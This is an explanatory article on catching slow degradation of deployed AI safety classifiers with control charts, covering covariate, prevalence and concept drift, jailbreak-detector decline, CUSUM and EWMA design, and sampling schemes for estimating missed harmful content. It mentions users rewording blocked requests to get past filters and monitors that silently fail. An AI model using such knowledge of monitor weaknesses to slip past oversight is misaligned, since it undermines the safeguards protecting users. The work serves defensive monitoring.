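# Detecting slow degradation of deployed AI safety classifiers with control charts

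## How a safety classifier gets worse after launch

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that reads the requests users send to an AI system, the system's answers or both, scores each for harm, and flags those whose score reaches a threshold. The system may then refuse to answer, or a human reviewer may look at the exchange. Companies run a separate classifier because the main model's safety training sometimes fails and is expensive to repeat, whereas a classifier can be small and quick to update. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe one with 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor sells to business customers.

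A safety classifier's parameters stay fixed after launch, but the traffic it screens and the rules on what counts as harmful both change. It can therefore get worse for months without producing an error message. Manufacturers have a similar problem with machines that drift out of adjustment while each part they produce still looks normal. Their standard tool is the control chart, which plots a measurement over time against limits that it should rarely cross unless something has changed.

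### Threshold and error rates

Operators usually choose the threshold based on how much harmless traffic they are willing to flag. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, use a common method. They score a few thousand harmless prompts, then take the lowest threshold that at most 1% of them reach. A lower threshold would catch more harmful prompts but also flag more harmless ones, so each threshold has its own pair of error rates, one for harmful prompts missed and one for harmless prompts flagged.

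A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, so the prevalence (the share of traffic that is truly harmful) is 0.01%. At launch, the classifier flags 950 of those 1,000 and misses 50, so its recall (the share of harmful exchanges it flags) is 95% and its miss rate is 5%. It raises 5,000 flags a day in all, a flag rate of 0.05% of traffic. The other 4,050 flags fall on harmless exchanges, so the false-positive rate (the share of harmless exchanges it flags) is about 0.04%. Precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 950 out of 5,000, or 19%.

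Four flags in five are wrong, then, although the classifier errs on only one harmless exchange in about 2,500. Harmful exchanges are so rare that even a tiny error rate on the rest swamps them. At the 1% false-positive rate common in research, the same service would raise 100,000 false flags a day and precision would drop below 1%. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f, the relations are:

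flag rate = πr + (1 − π)f

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The operator sees the 5,000 flags, and reviewers can estimate precision by reading a sample of them. Recall is much harder to measure because the 50 missed exchanges are among 9,995,000 unflagged ones, or about one in 200,000. Leong (2026) writes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier can fall from 95% to 80% accuracy without giving any error signal until true labels arrive, which may take days or weeks in production.

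### What changes after launch

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the rule for judging them stays the same. For example, inputs get longer if users begin to paste whole documents into a chat, and a harmful passage may then sit inside a lot of harmless text. *LongGuard* (2026) reports tests of 15 classifiers on harmful text with harmless padding, and the effect of length varied widely. WildGuard caught 86% of the harmful texts at about 250 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) but 0.09% at 32,000, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 84% to 69%.

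Prevalence shift is a change in the share of traffic that is harmful. Suppose harmful exchanges in the hypothetical service double to 2,000 a day and are of the same kind as before. The classifier is unchanged and its recall stays at 95%, but it now misses 100 harmful exchanges a day instead of 50, and its precision rises to 32%.

Concept drift is a change in which inputs count as harmful. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which used to mean ham and became a political insult in Britain. A sentence that was harmless when annotators labelled the training data may need flagging a few years later. A policy change redefines harmful content overnight, while the classifier keeps applying the old rule. For newspaper moderation, *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) mentions new hate-speech regulation and a manager's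 decision to raise the bar for restricting comments.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Justen and colleagues follow an older convention, using "concept drift" for any change in the data and "real concept drift" only for changes in the judging rule. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, uses "data drift" for covariate shift.

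Updating the guarded model can also make the classifier less accurate. A classifier that screens answers will receive different answers from the new model. Probes depend even more closely on the model, because they are small classifiers that read its internal activations instead of its text. Shire and Kim built probes on public models, froze each probe and its threshold, and then swapped in a later release of the model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5% after a single update. The probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, a common quality measure, changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison. The probes still ranked prompts well, but their scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold. *Do Activation Monitors Survive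 Model Updates?* (2026) reports that probes mostly keep working after quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision, but often degrade after fine-tuning, which trains the model further.

Finally, users adapt to the filter, because those whose requests it blocks try other wordings and share the ones that work.

### Slow decline, sudden drop and outage

These causes produce different curves. In the running example of slow decline, recall falls one point a month, from 95% to 90% over five months, while prevalence and the false-positive rate stay fixed. If recall falls evenly, the classifier misses about 3,750 more harmful exchanges over those five months than it would have if recall had stayed at 95%. The table compares this decline with the doubling of harmful traffic described above.

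| Per day | At launch | After five months of slow decline | Harmful traffic doubles instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 950 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Missed | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| False flags | 4,050 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| All flags | 5,000 | 4,950 | 5,950 |
| Recall | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Precision | 19.0% | 18.2% | 31.9% |

The number of misses has doubled in both cases, but nobody sees the increase. In the slow decline, the visible count of flags per day has fallen by 50. Chance alone moves a daily count of 5,000 by about 70 in either direction, even without differences between weekdays and weekends, so the decline isn't noticeable on a dashboard.

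A sudden drop in performance tends to be easier to notice than a gradual decline. It happens at an identifiable time and often has a known cause, such as a model release or a news event. When recall halved in Shire and Kim's experiment, the false-positive rate also fell to about one eighteenth of its old value, so an operator watching the flag rate would have seen flags nearly vanish.

In an outage, the classifier stops giving valid scores. Most outages trigger ordinary software alarms, but some do not. When Leong tested reasoning models as safety monitors with output capped at 16 tokens, three models returned no valid score in 100 attempts because their hidden reasoning used up the allowance. The surrounding software recorded the empty replies as a default score. A partial outage can look like a slow decline. If one exchange in twenty skips the classifier because of a time-out, recall in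 the invented service falls from 95% to about 90%. But false flags also fall by a twentieth, so total flags drop to 4,750, a much larger change than the slow decline causes.

Control charts are best suited to the slow case, since the other two are often obvious without them. Walter Shewhart devised the chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s for the manufacture of telephone equipment. The user records a statistic, such as the weekly share of known harmful test items that the classifier misses, during a baseline period of normal operation. The mean over that period becomes the centre line. The control limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below it, and a normally distributed statistic falls outside them by chance about once in 370 points. After the baseline period, any point outside the limits is an alarm, and someone looks for the cause. Shewhart's original chart tests each point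 separately, so it is slow to detect small changes; later designs combine evidence from many points. In every version the limits describe normal variation, not acceptable performance, so a classifier with a steady recall of 60% would not set off an alarm except by chance.

### How fast classifiers decline

The closest measurement for AI systems comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The data run from February to December 2023 and contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Its miss rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month, somewhat more slowly than in the running example.

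In this study, the harmless requests and about 900 jailbreaks from online forums and prompt-sharing sites have real timestamps. The other 3,000 jailbreaks come from a simulation. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreak texts from archived copies of a website where users voted on them, and drew ten a day, half in proportion to each text's votes and half in proportion to how fast its votes were rising. Each text so appears at about the time it became popular, but the daily mix is a model of what users might have done. The researchers also assumed that the correct label of a prompt never changes, so the decline they measured comes from covariate shift, not concept drift.

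Studies of online comment moderation use data with fully real dates and show steeper falls in performance. Justen and colleagues had 256,173 reader comments from a large German newspaper, each with a professional moderator's decision. They trained a classifier on comments from November 2018 to the start of testing in November 2019, then tested it month by month. Its F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.655 to 0.473 by June 2020. Much of the loss came between January and March, when F1 fell from 0.641 to 0.525 as the COVID-19 pandemic filled the comments with words that were not in the training data. They also report an earlier Italian study by Florio and colleagues, in which two hate-speech classifiers lost 0.23 and 0.28 of F1 within six months of test data. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on hate vocabulary across the past century, describes sharp drops of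 this kind as a consistent finding.

Part of such a fall may come from later comments being harder to judge, rather than from the classifier ageing. Justen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period, about a third of them from the test months. It declined too, from 0.693 to 0.572. The effect of old data is therefore the growth in the gap between the two classifiers, from 0.04 to 0.10, rather than the first classifier's whole drop of 0.18. Their other test also points to ageing, since classifiers trained on one four-month block lost up to 0.31 of F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. These word-count models predate the era of large language models and had a fixed vocabulary, so they could not handle new words and are a poor guide to how fast a current classifier declines.

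The same caution applies even more to Di Bonaventura and colleagues, who ran 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. The model's training data extend to October 2023, later than every post in the test, so the fall is not evidence of decline after launch. It shows that some years are harder to classify than others, which complicates comparing this month's score with last year's.

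Evidence from live service is scarcer. Sangfor put its classifier into production on 30 March 2026, and between April and June its staff had to add 15 new kinds of threat. For one of them, requests for help with gambling, Ming and colleagues report that the launch version caught 42.58% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 17.79% of harmless ones. For another, it caught 97% of harmful requests but also flagged 67% of harmless ones, so a classifier can flag too much unfamiliar traffic as well as too little. The team picked these threats because the classifier handled them badly, so the figures don't measure recall over all traffic. They do show that standing benchmarks can miss such weaknesses. The launch version's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.94 on six general safety benchmarks, but between 0.22 and 0.84 on six of the new threats.

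Other experiments do not track degradation over calendar time. *LongGuard* used artificial padding. Shire and Kim used real model releases but made their own probes. Leong's simulated streams switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and Leong says they test the detection of a change in scores, not of lost accuracy. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added random noise to a classifier's inputs. These experiments can show that a mechanism exists and how much damage it can do, but not how often it occurs or how many months it takes.

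The vendor of a hosted classifier may also change it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which toxicity scores from Perspective, a public scoring service, changed enough between evaluation periods to alter the ranking of the models being compared.

### What retraining restores

Retraining restores much of the lost performance. With thresholds set to allow a 0.1% false-positive rate, Piet and colleagues' detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period without retraining and 99.7% with weekly retraining. The improvement was the same whether humans labelled each week's prompts or the detector learned from its own labels from the week before. At Sangfor, retraining on purpose-made examples raised recall on the gambling requests from 42.58% to 98.88% and cut false positives to 1.50%. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about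 two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's older manual procedure.

A detector can learn from its own verdicts only while most of them are right. When Piet and colleagues gave it one week of human labels at the start instead of a month, and retrained it monthly, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. It caught 95.5% without any retraining, and 99.8% when retrained on human labels on the same schedule. On two families of machine-generated attacks that were absent from the data, the detector retrained weekly caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that drew a harmful answer. At Sangfor, people still confirm each new threat before retraining begins. One of the 15 threats, attacks in languages with little training data, went back to human staff after two automatic attempts failed.

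## How control charts accumulate evidence of a small change

Retraining can restore much of a classifier's lost recall, but an operator has to notice the loss first. In the running example, recall falls by one point a month, which is less than the random variation between weekly measurements. A chart can still detect the decline if it combines evidence from many weeks. The CUSUM and the EWMA, two designs from the 1950s, do this, unlike Shewhart's chart.

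### The Shewhart chart

On a Shewhart chart with baseline mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ, an observation x sets off an alarm if

|x − μ₀| > Lσ

The upper limit is p₀ + Lσ, where p₀ is the baseline miss rate, σ is the standard deviation of x, the share of n items that the classifier misses, and L is nearly always 3. At the baseline miss rate, σ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). Suppose the operator runs 100 items known to be harmful through the classifier each week. If the baseline miss rate is 5%, σ is 2.2 percentage points and the upper limit is 11.5%, so 12 or more misses trigger the alarm.

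Shewhart justified setting the limits at 3 standard deviations with Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that no more than about 11% of observations from a stable process fall outside them, whatever their distribution. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) recounts this and adds that the limits were linked soon afterwards to normal theory, which gives a much lower figure of 0.3%.

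Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the mean number of observations until an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. For a Shewhart chart, if each point independently has the same probability q of falling outside the limits, the average run length is 1/q. When nothing has changed and the data are normally distributed, q is 0.0027, which gives the 370 points between false alarms.

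If the mean rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the upper limit is still two standard deviations away, so only 2.3% of points cross it and the average wait for an alarm is 44 points. After a rise of half a standard deviation, the average wait is 155 points. A rise of three standard deviations puts half of all points over the limit, and the average wait is two points. Because the chart tests each point on its own, thirty points in a row can lie slightly above the centre line without setting off an alarm, even though such a run would hardly ever happen by chance.

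JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a tutorial from a statistical software maker, compares control charts on simulated colour measurements from a printing process. The mean rises by one standard deviation at the 36th point. The Shewhart chart gives no alarm in the 35 points that follow, but the CUSUM and EWMA charts both give one at point 43.

Individual run lengths also vary widely around the average. On a Shewhart chart with an average run length of 370, half of all false alarms come within 256 points and a tenth within 39. Published figures also usually assume favourable conditions. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, the guide to another statistics package, notes that the package's calculators assume a known baseline and a shift present from the first observation.

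### The CUSUM

The simplest way to use past observations is to add up their deviations from the baseline mean. The total stays near zero while the mean is unchanged and climbs steadily after the mean rises. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an open textbook, plots this total for a process whose mean rises at the eighth sample, and the change in direction is easy to see. But a plain running total has no control limits. A run of good results also lowers the total, and later bad results must offset that decrease before the total looks unusual.

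The CUSUM that E. S. Page published in 1954 solves both problems. To detect an increase, the user starts from C₀ = 0 and computes after each observation

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ₀)/σ − k)

with an alarm when C reaches the limit h. The allowance k makes the sum drift down while nothing has changed, and the floor at zero stops it from storing credit. Users normally set k to half the smallest shift they want to catch, in standard deviations. With k = 0.5, an observation exactly at the baseline mean lowers the sum by 0.5. After a lasting rise of one standard deviation, the average observation adds 0.5, so the sum reaches a limit of 5 in about ten observations. A higher h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. To catch decreases as well, the user runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

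The same chart has a more general form, which also works for data that are not normal. Let f₀ be the probability distribution of an observation before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. Then

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)])

Each observation adds its log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the observation is more probable after the change than before it. The ratio is on average negative before the change and positive after it. For normal data with σ = 1 and a shift of size δ, the ratio equals δ(x − μ₀ − δ/2), which is δ times the earlier formula with k = δ/2.

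*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated example in which the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see in a plot of the raw values. A CUSUM with a limit of 2 gave an alarm 60 observations after the change. This was unusually fast, since the average delay for that shift and limit is over 200 observations. With a limit of 1, the CUSUM would have given a false alarm at observation 112.

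### The EWMA

S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average chart in 1959. It starts from z₀ = μ₀ and plots

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the newest observation counts for 20% of the average, the one before it for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. A smaller λ gives a longer memory and suits smaller shifts, while λ = 1 turns the chart back into Shewhart's. The control limits are

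μ₀ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ) · [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ])

The bracket matters only for the first few points, when the average contains little data. With λ = 0.2 and L = 3, the limits then settle at one standard deviation of a single observation on either side of the centre. A lasting shift of that size therefore moves the average to the limit, and random variation soon pushes it past.

Zwetsloot and colleagues say the EWMA is easier to understand but ad hoc, while the CUSUM has some optimal properties. In practice, the two charts detect small shifts about equally fast. The table lists average run lengths for common designs of each chart, with shifts measured in standard deviations of a single plotted point.

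| Chart | No change | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, L = 3 | 370 | 155 | 44 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.1, L = 2.814 | 500 | 31 | 10.3 |

The first and last CUSUM figures match those in JMP's training material, and the middle one comes from a standard approximation. The EWMA figures are from a table Lucas and Saccucci published in 1990. In this comparison, the CUSUM and the EWMA give fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and still detect both shifts at least four times as fast.

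Shewhart charts detect large shifts slightly faster than a CUSUM or an EWMA does. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore support the common advice to run a Shewhart chart alongside one of the other two. They also recommend Shewhart charts for brief disturbances, which may end before a slower average has moved far. For a safety classifier, the Shewhart chart would detect a bad model release, and the CUSUM or EWMA would detect a slow decline.

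### Run rules

Many users add run rules to make a Shewhart chart more sensitive. These rules give an alarm for unlikely patterns inside the limits, such as nine points in a row on the same side of the centre line, or two out of three points more than two standard deviations from it on the same side. According to JMP, adding three such rules cuts the average wait for an alarm after a one-standard-deviation shift from 44 points to 10, which is as good as a CUSUM, but greatly increases false alarms.

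Each rule added to a control chart makes false alarms more frequent. For example, one rule raises an alarm when nine points in a row fall on the same side of the center line. While nothing has changed, each point is equally likely to fall on either side, so such a run occurs on average once in 511 points. Adding this rule alone shortens the average time between false alarms from 370 points to about 215.

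Some researchers have added run rules to the CUSUM and the EWMA. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) repeated two of these studies with corrected alarm limits. A plain CUSUM with k = 0.4933 beat every version with run rules, and a plain EWMA with λ = 0.1 beat the EWMA that waits for two points in a row outside the limits. The original EWMA study had compared its new charts with many others but not with the standard EWMA. Run rules are a reasonable addition for an operator who can only draw a Shewhart chart, but there is little reason to use them when software offers the CUSUM and the EWMA.

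### In what sense the CUSUM is optimal

No alarm rule gives the shortest average delay for every possible time of change, because a rule can always shorten the delay for one time by being more sensitive then and less sensitive later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged rules by their worst case, the largest average delay over all times of change and all possible observations before the change. He compared only rules whose average run length without a change is at least some number γ. For a CUSUM, the worst case occurs when the sum is zero at the time of the change.

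Lorden's proof treats the CUSUM as many tests run at once. A new test of "changed" against "unchanged" begins at every observation and adds up log-likelihood ratios from there. The CUSUM signals when the first of these tests reaches the limit. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe two consequences. If each test has a probability of at most α of ever giving a false alarm, the CUSUM's average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α. Its average delay is also no longer than that of a single test begun at the moment of the change. A limit of ln γ therefore guarantees an average run length of at least γ. As γ grows, the delay approaches ln γ divided by the average evidence per observation after the change, and Lorden showed that no rule can do better asymptotically.

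His result was only asymptotic. Fifteen years later, Moustakides proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986). *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) restates this result as holding for every γ of 1 or more.

Both theorems assume independent observations and an abrupt change from one known distribution to another. For a safety classifier, this means the miss rate jumps from 5% to, say, 10% and stays there. A CUSUM designed for a jump to 10% still works for jumps of other sizes, but it is no longer the best rule. Zwetsloot and colleagues stress that its inventors never meant it to detect shifts of all sizes efficiently. Lorden also analysed a version for a jump of unknown size, which tries all sizes above a minimum and uses the one that fits the data best. This version is asymptotically optimal for each of those sizes,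 but it requires more computing and a somewhat higher alarm limit.

These results don't cover a gradual decline. In 1998, Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to observations that depend on one another or have changing distributions, but he assumed that the average evidence per observation settles to a constant. While a miss rate is still rising, each week brings more evidence than the last. So the theorems don't show that a CUSUM detects such a decline fastest, and its performance has to be worked out case by case.

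### A CUSUM for missed harmful items

The classifier either catches or misses each test item, so each result is a yes or no. Hospitals have long had the same kind of data, with deaths or complications in place of misses. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) says the CUSUM for such data was first widely applied in surgery, and credits Reynolds and Stoumbos with the method for choosing the chart's limit. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes the chart as a test of whether the failure rate rose from p₀ to p₁ starting with some unknown patient.

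The scores come straight from the log-likelihood ratio, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives them in this form:

miss: ln(p₁/p₀)

catch: ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

Suppose the operator wants to detect a doubling of the miss rate from 5% to 10%. Each miss then adds ln 2 = 0.693 to a running sum and each catch subtracts 0.054, so about 13 catches cancel one miss. The sum starts at zero, never goes below it, and triggers an alarm when it reaches 5. Eight misses in a row would trigger the alarm, but so could misses spread among catches, if they are frequent enough to outweigh the catches over time.

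At a true miss rate of 5%, the average item lowers the sum by d₀ = 0.0167. At 10%, it raises the sum by d₁ = 0.0207. The usual approximations for the average run lengths are

with no change: (eʰ − h − 1)/d₀ = (148.4 − 6)/0.0167 ≈ 8,500 items

after the step: (h + e⁻ʰ − 1)/d₁ = 4.007/0.0207 ≈ 194 items

An operator testing 100 items a week would get a false alarm about every 85 weeks and would detect a doubling of the miss rate after about two weeks. By then, the hypothetical service would have missed about 700 more harmful exchanges than usual, if the miss rate rises as much on live traffic as on the test items.

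These formulas assume that the sum stops exactly at the limit, but the last miss carries it past 5 by about 0.24 on average. Allowing for this overshoot gives roughly 11,000 items between false alarms and 207 to detection, so the formulas underestimate the number of items between false alarms but estimate the delay accurately. Lorden's guarantee is little practical help here, because a limit of 5 guarantees only e⁵, or 148, items between false alarms. Many users set the limit by simulation instead, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* does for hospital indicators.

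Raising the limit h can be worthwhile because, under these formulas, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 increases the approximate interval between false alarms from 8,500 to almost 24,000 items, and the delay in detecting a doubling from 194 to 242 items.

A weekly Shewhart chart would do nearly as well as the CUSUM on this particular step. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the classifier misses 11 or more of the week's 100 items, false alarms come every 87 weeks on average and a doubling of the miss rate takes 2.4 weeks to detect. The weekly count pools 100 results, so a rise from 5% to 10% is 2.3 times its standard deviation. SigmaXL gives a similar example with groups of four measurements, for which a shift of one standard deviation is as easy to detect as a shift of two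 in single measurements. The CUSUM's advantage grows as the step shrinks. For a rise from 5% to 7%, the Shewhart chart takes 11 weeks and the CUSUM eight or nine, even though this CUSUM was designed for a larger step.

The gap in detection time can be much wider. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated a rise in the share of patients who received a bone scan that guidelines did not recommend. On average, a Shewhart chart for proportions took 23.0 quarters to detect the change, a CUSUM for yes/no data took 6.7, and an EWMA took 5.5. The EWMA's lead is consistent with the CUSUM's optimality theorems, which concern worst-case delay for a step of exactly the assumed size, when the charts being compared have the same average run length in the absence of a change.

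Rare events make every chart slow. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) describes monitoring births for low Apgar scores, a sign of poor health in a newborn. One of its simulated charts took 710 births to signal a rise in the rate of low scores from 0.60% to 0.90%, even though it gave a false alarm every 1,730 births. The second run length is less than 3 times the first, compared with more than 40 times in the example above. A classifier with a miss rate below 1% would pose the same difficulty, because 100 test items would often contain no misses.

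### The same chart during a slow decline

In the running example the miss rate does not jump from 5% to 10% but climbs there by about 0.23 percentage points a week.

At a miss rate p, the average item changes the sum by

0.693p − 0.054(1 − p)

which is zero at p = 7.2%. Below that rate the sum tends to fall back to the floor, even though the classifier is already worse than at launch. The miss rate passes 7.2% just before the tenth week. From then on, the sum rises by a little more each week. The table follows it on the assumption that every week's misses exactly match the current miss rate.

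| Week | Miss rate | Tendency of the sum per week | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | −1.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.1% | −0.81 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.3% | +0.05 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 7.8% | +0.39 | 0.4 |
| 14 | 8.2% | +0.74 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 8.7% | +1.08 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 8.9% | +1.25 | 4.6 |

The sum reaches 5 a few days after week 17, when the miss rate is 9.0%. By then the service has missed about 2,400 more harmful exchanges than it would have at its launch recall, over three times the excess after the sudden doubling.

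Real counts vary, and in a typical week chance moves the sum by about 2, a large part of the distance to the limit of 5. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, lucky weeks cannot fully offset unlucky ones, and an alarm often comes earlier than it would without noise. An approximate calculation can include this effect by using, at each moment, the chart's alarm rate for the current miss rate. On average, the alarm then comes after roughly 11 weeks, at a miss rate of about 7.5% and with about 970 extra misses. Only about one run in twenty lasts beyond week 17, so the noise-free figure is closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

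Part of this speed comes from random variation, which also causes false alarms. Even if recall had not declined, the chart would have about a one in ten chance of giving an alarm within 11 weeks. An early alarm during a slow decline is therefore correct but weakly supported, and whoever investigates it may find a miss rate that is hard to distinguish from 5%.

The weekly Shewhart chart with an alarm at 11 misses would take about 12 weeks on average to detect this decline, so a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the miss rate is only slightly faster. The CUSUM discards much of the early evidence because it scores a miss rate of 6% or 7% as closer to normal operation than to a doubling.

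An EWMA has a different weakness on a slope because its average lags behind the true rate. Once a steady rise has lasted for some time, the lag is (1 − λ)/λ observations, or four weeks for λ = 0.2 and nine for λ = 0.1. On the weekly miss rates, an EWMA with λ = 0.2 and L = 3 has an upper limit of 7.2%. Without random variation, the average would cross that limit after about 13 weeks, when the true miss rate is 8.1%.

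### Tuning to a smaller shift

The operator can also design the CUSUM for a rise from 5% to 7%. A miss then adds only ln(0.07/0.05) = 0.336 and a catch subtracts 0.021. An alarm limit of 3.5 keeps the rate of false alarms nearly the same. The next table compares the two designs, using the usual approximations for the run lengths and ignoring chance in the last row.

| | Designed for 10% | Designed for 7% |
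|---|---|---|
| Alarm limit | 5 | 3.5 |
| Items between false alarms | 8,500 | 8,400 |
| Miss rate above which the sum tends upward | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Items to detect a step to 10% | 194 | 220 |
| Items to detect a step to 7% | 800 | 670 |
| Alarm during the slow decline | week 17, at 9.0% | week 13, at 8.1% |

The more sensitive design detects a sudden doubling about 26 items, or two days, later than the other chart, but it detects the smaller step 130 items sooner. During the slow decline, its sum starts to rise after about four weeks instead of ten, and without noise its alarm comes four weeks earlier. With random variation included, the alarm comes only about one week earlier, because that variation already makes many of the other chart's alarms come sooner. The smaller design shift is still the better choice for an operator mainly worried about slow decline, and a Shewhart chart can be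 run alongside it to catch sudden failures.

Tuning a chart to ever smaller shifts eventually stops helping. A chart designed for a rise from 5% to 5.5% would need thousands of items to detect it, and by then the decline in the example would have gone much further. It would also raise alarms for changes too small to act on. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend designing the CUSUM for the smallest shift that is important enough to detect quickly, so the choice of shift depends on how much harm is acceptable as well as on statistics.

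Labelling more items helps more than choosing a better chart. With 400 items a week and a limit of 4.8, which keeps false alarms about 85 weeks apart, the chart designed for a 7% miss rate would, without noise, raise an alarm between weeks 9 and 10, when the miss rate is 7.2%, instead of in week 13. All these figures assume that the baseline miss rate is exactly 5% and that the operator can find hundreds of harmful items a week that resemble what users send.

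## Which exchanges to label, and how much the labels reveal

Harmful exchanges that resemble current traffic are hard to collect, because an operator can easily find only those the classifier has already flagged. Reviewers' verdicts on those flags measure the classifier's precision, which does not depend on how many harmful exchanges went unflagged. In the running example, precision is 19% whether the classifier misses 50 harmful exchanges a day or 5,000.

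A fall in recall barely lowers precision if everything else stays the same. After five months of slow decline, a team that reads 2,000 flagged exchanges a week would find about 364 harmful ones instead of 380. But chance alone moves that count by about 18, and a small rise in harmful traffic would cancel the difference. To estimate recall, the team has to label unflagged exchanges too.

### Random samples of unflagged traffic

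To build an audit sample, a team draws exchanges from live traffic using a known random rule, and people or a model label them. The simplest rule gives every unflagged exchange the same chance of being drawn. If about one in 200,000 unflagged exchanges is a miss, a team that labels 2,000 a week will find one about every two years.

Recall could also be low in weeks when the labels turn up no misses. If 2,000 random labels contain none, the 95% upper bound on the share of exchanges that are misses is 0.15%, or about 15,000 a day. With 950 catches a day, recall could then be as low as 6%.

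Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general formula. With N random labels, prevalence π and recall r, the variance of the recall estimate is about

r(1 − r)/(Nπ)

Only the harmful exchanges in the sample add precision, and their expected number is Nπ. With 100 of them, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, but at a prevalence of 0.01%, finding 100 takes a million labels. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about software that searches records of AI agents for rule violations.

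Some methods avoid the labelling by assuming that recall is constant. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a model fails by taking the share of outputs above a score threshold, multiplying by precision and dividing by recall, both measured once on labelled data. At launch this gives the right answer for the hypothetical service, since 5,000 × 0.19 / 0.95 is 1,000 harmful exchanges. After five months of declining recall, the service flags 4,950 exchanges, and the same constants give an estimate of 990 harmful ones. The operator would mistake the loss of recall for a slight fall in harmful traffic.

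### Sampling by score

An unflagged exchange that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one that scored near zero. An operator can therefore label more of the high scorers and correct for the imbalance afterwards. If the sampling rule picks exchange i with probability qᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is a sum over the sample:

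estimated misses = Σ yᵢ/qᵢ

An exchange that the rule picks one time in 50 counts for 50 whenever it appears, so on average it counts once. The estimate is right on average for any set of probabilities, as long as none of them is zero. Doing the same for flagged exchanges gives the number of catches, and

estimated recall = estimated catches / (estimated catches + estimated misses)

Estimating the number of catches takes few labels. Labeling 500 flagged exchanges a week gives that number to within about 9%, which adds less than half a percentage point to the error in recall. Almost all of that error comes from estimating the number of misses.

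A common version sorts unflagged traffic into score bands and samples at random within each. If band b contains N_b exchanges, of which a share p_b are misses, and the team labels n_b of them, the variance of the estimated number of misses is about

Σ N_b² p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b

For a fixed total number of labels, this is smallest when n_b is proportional to N_b√(p_b(1 − p_b)), a rule called Neyman allocation. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, point out that an operator can rarely apply it, because estimating the variance in each band would take many labels. Their design allocates labels to each band in proportion to its size and samples suspicious items more often within the band.

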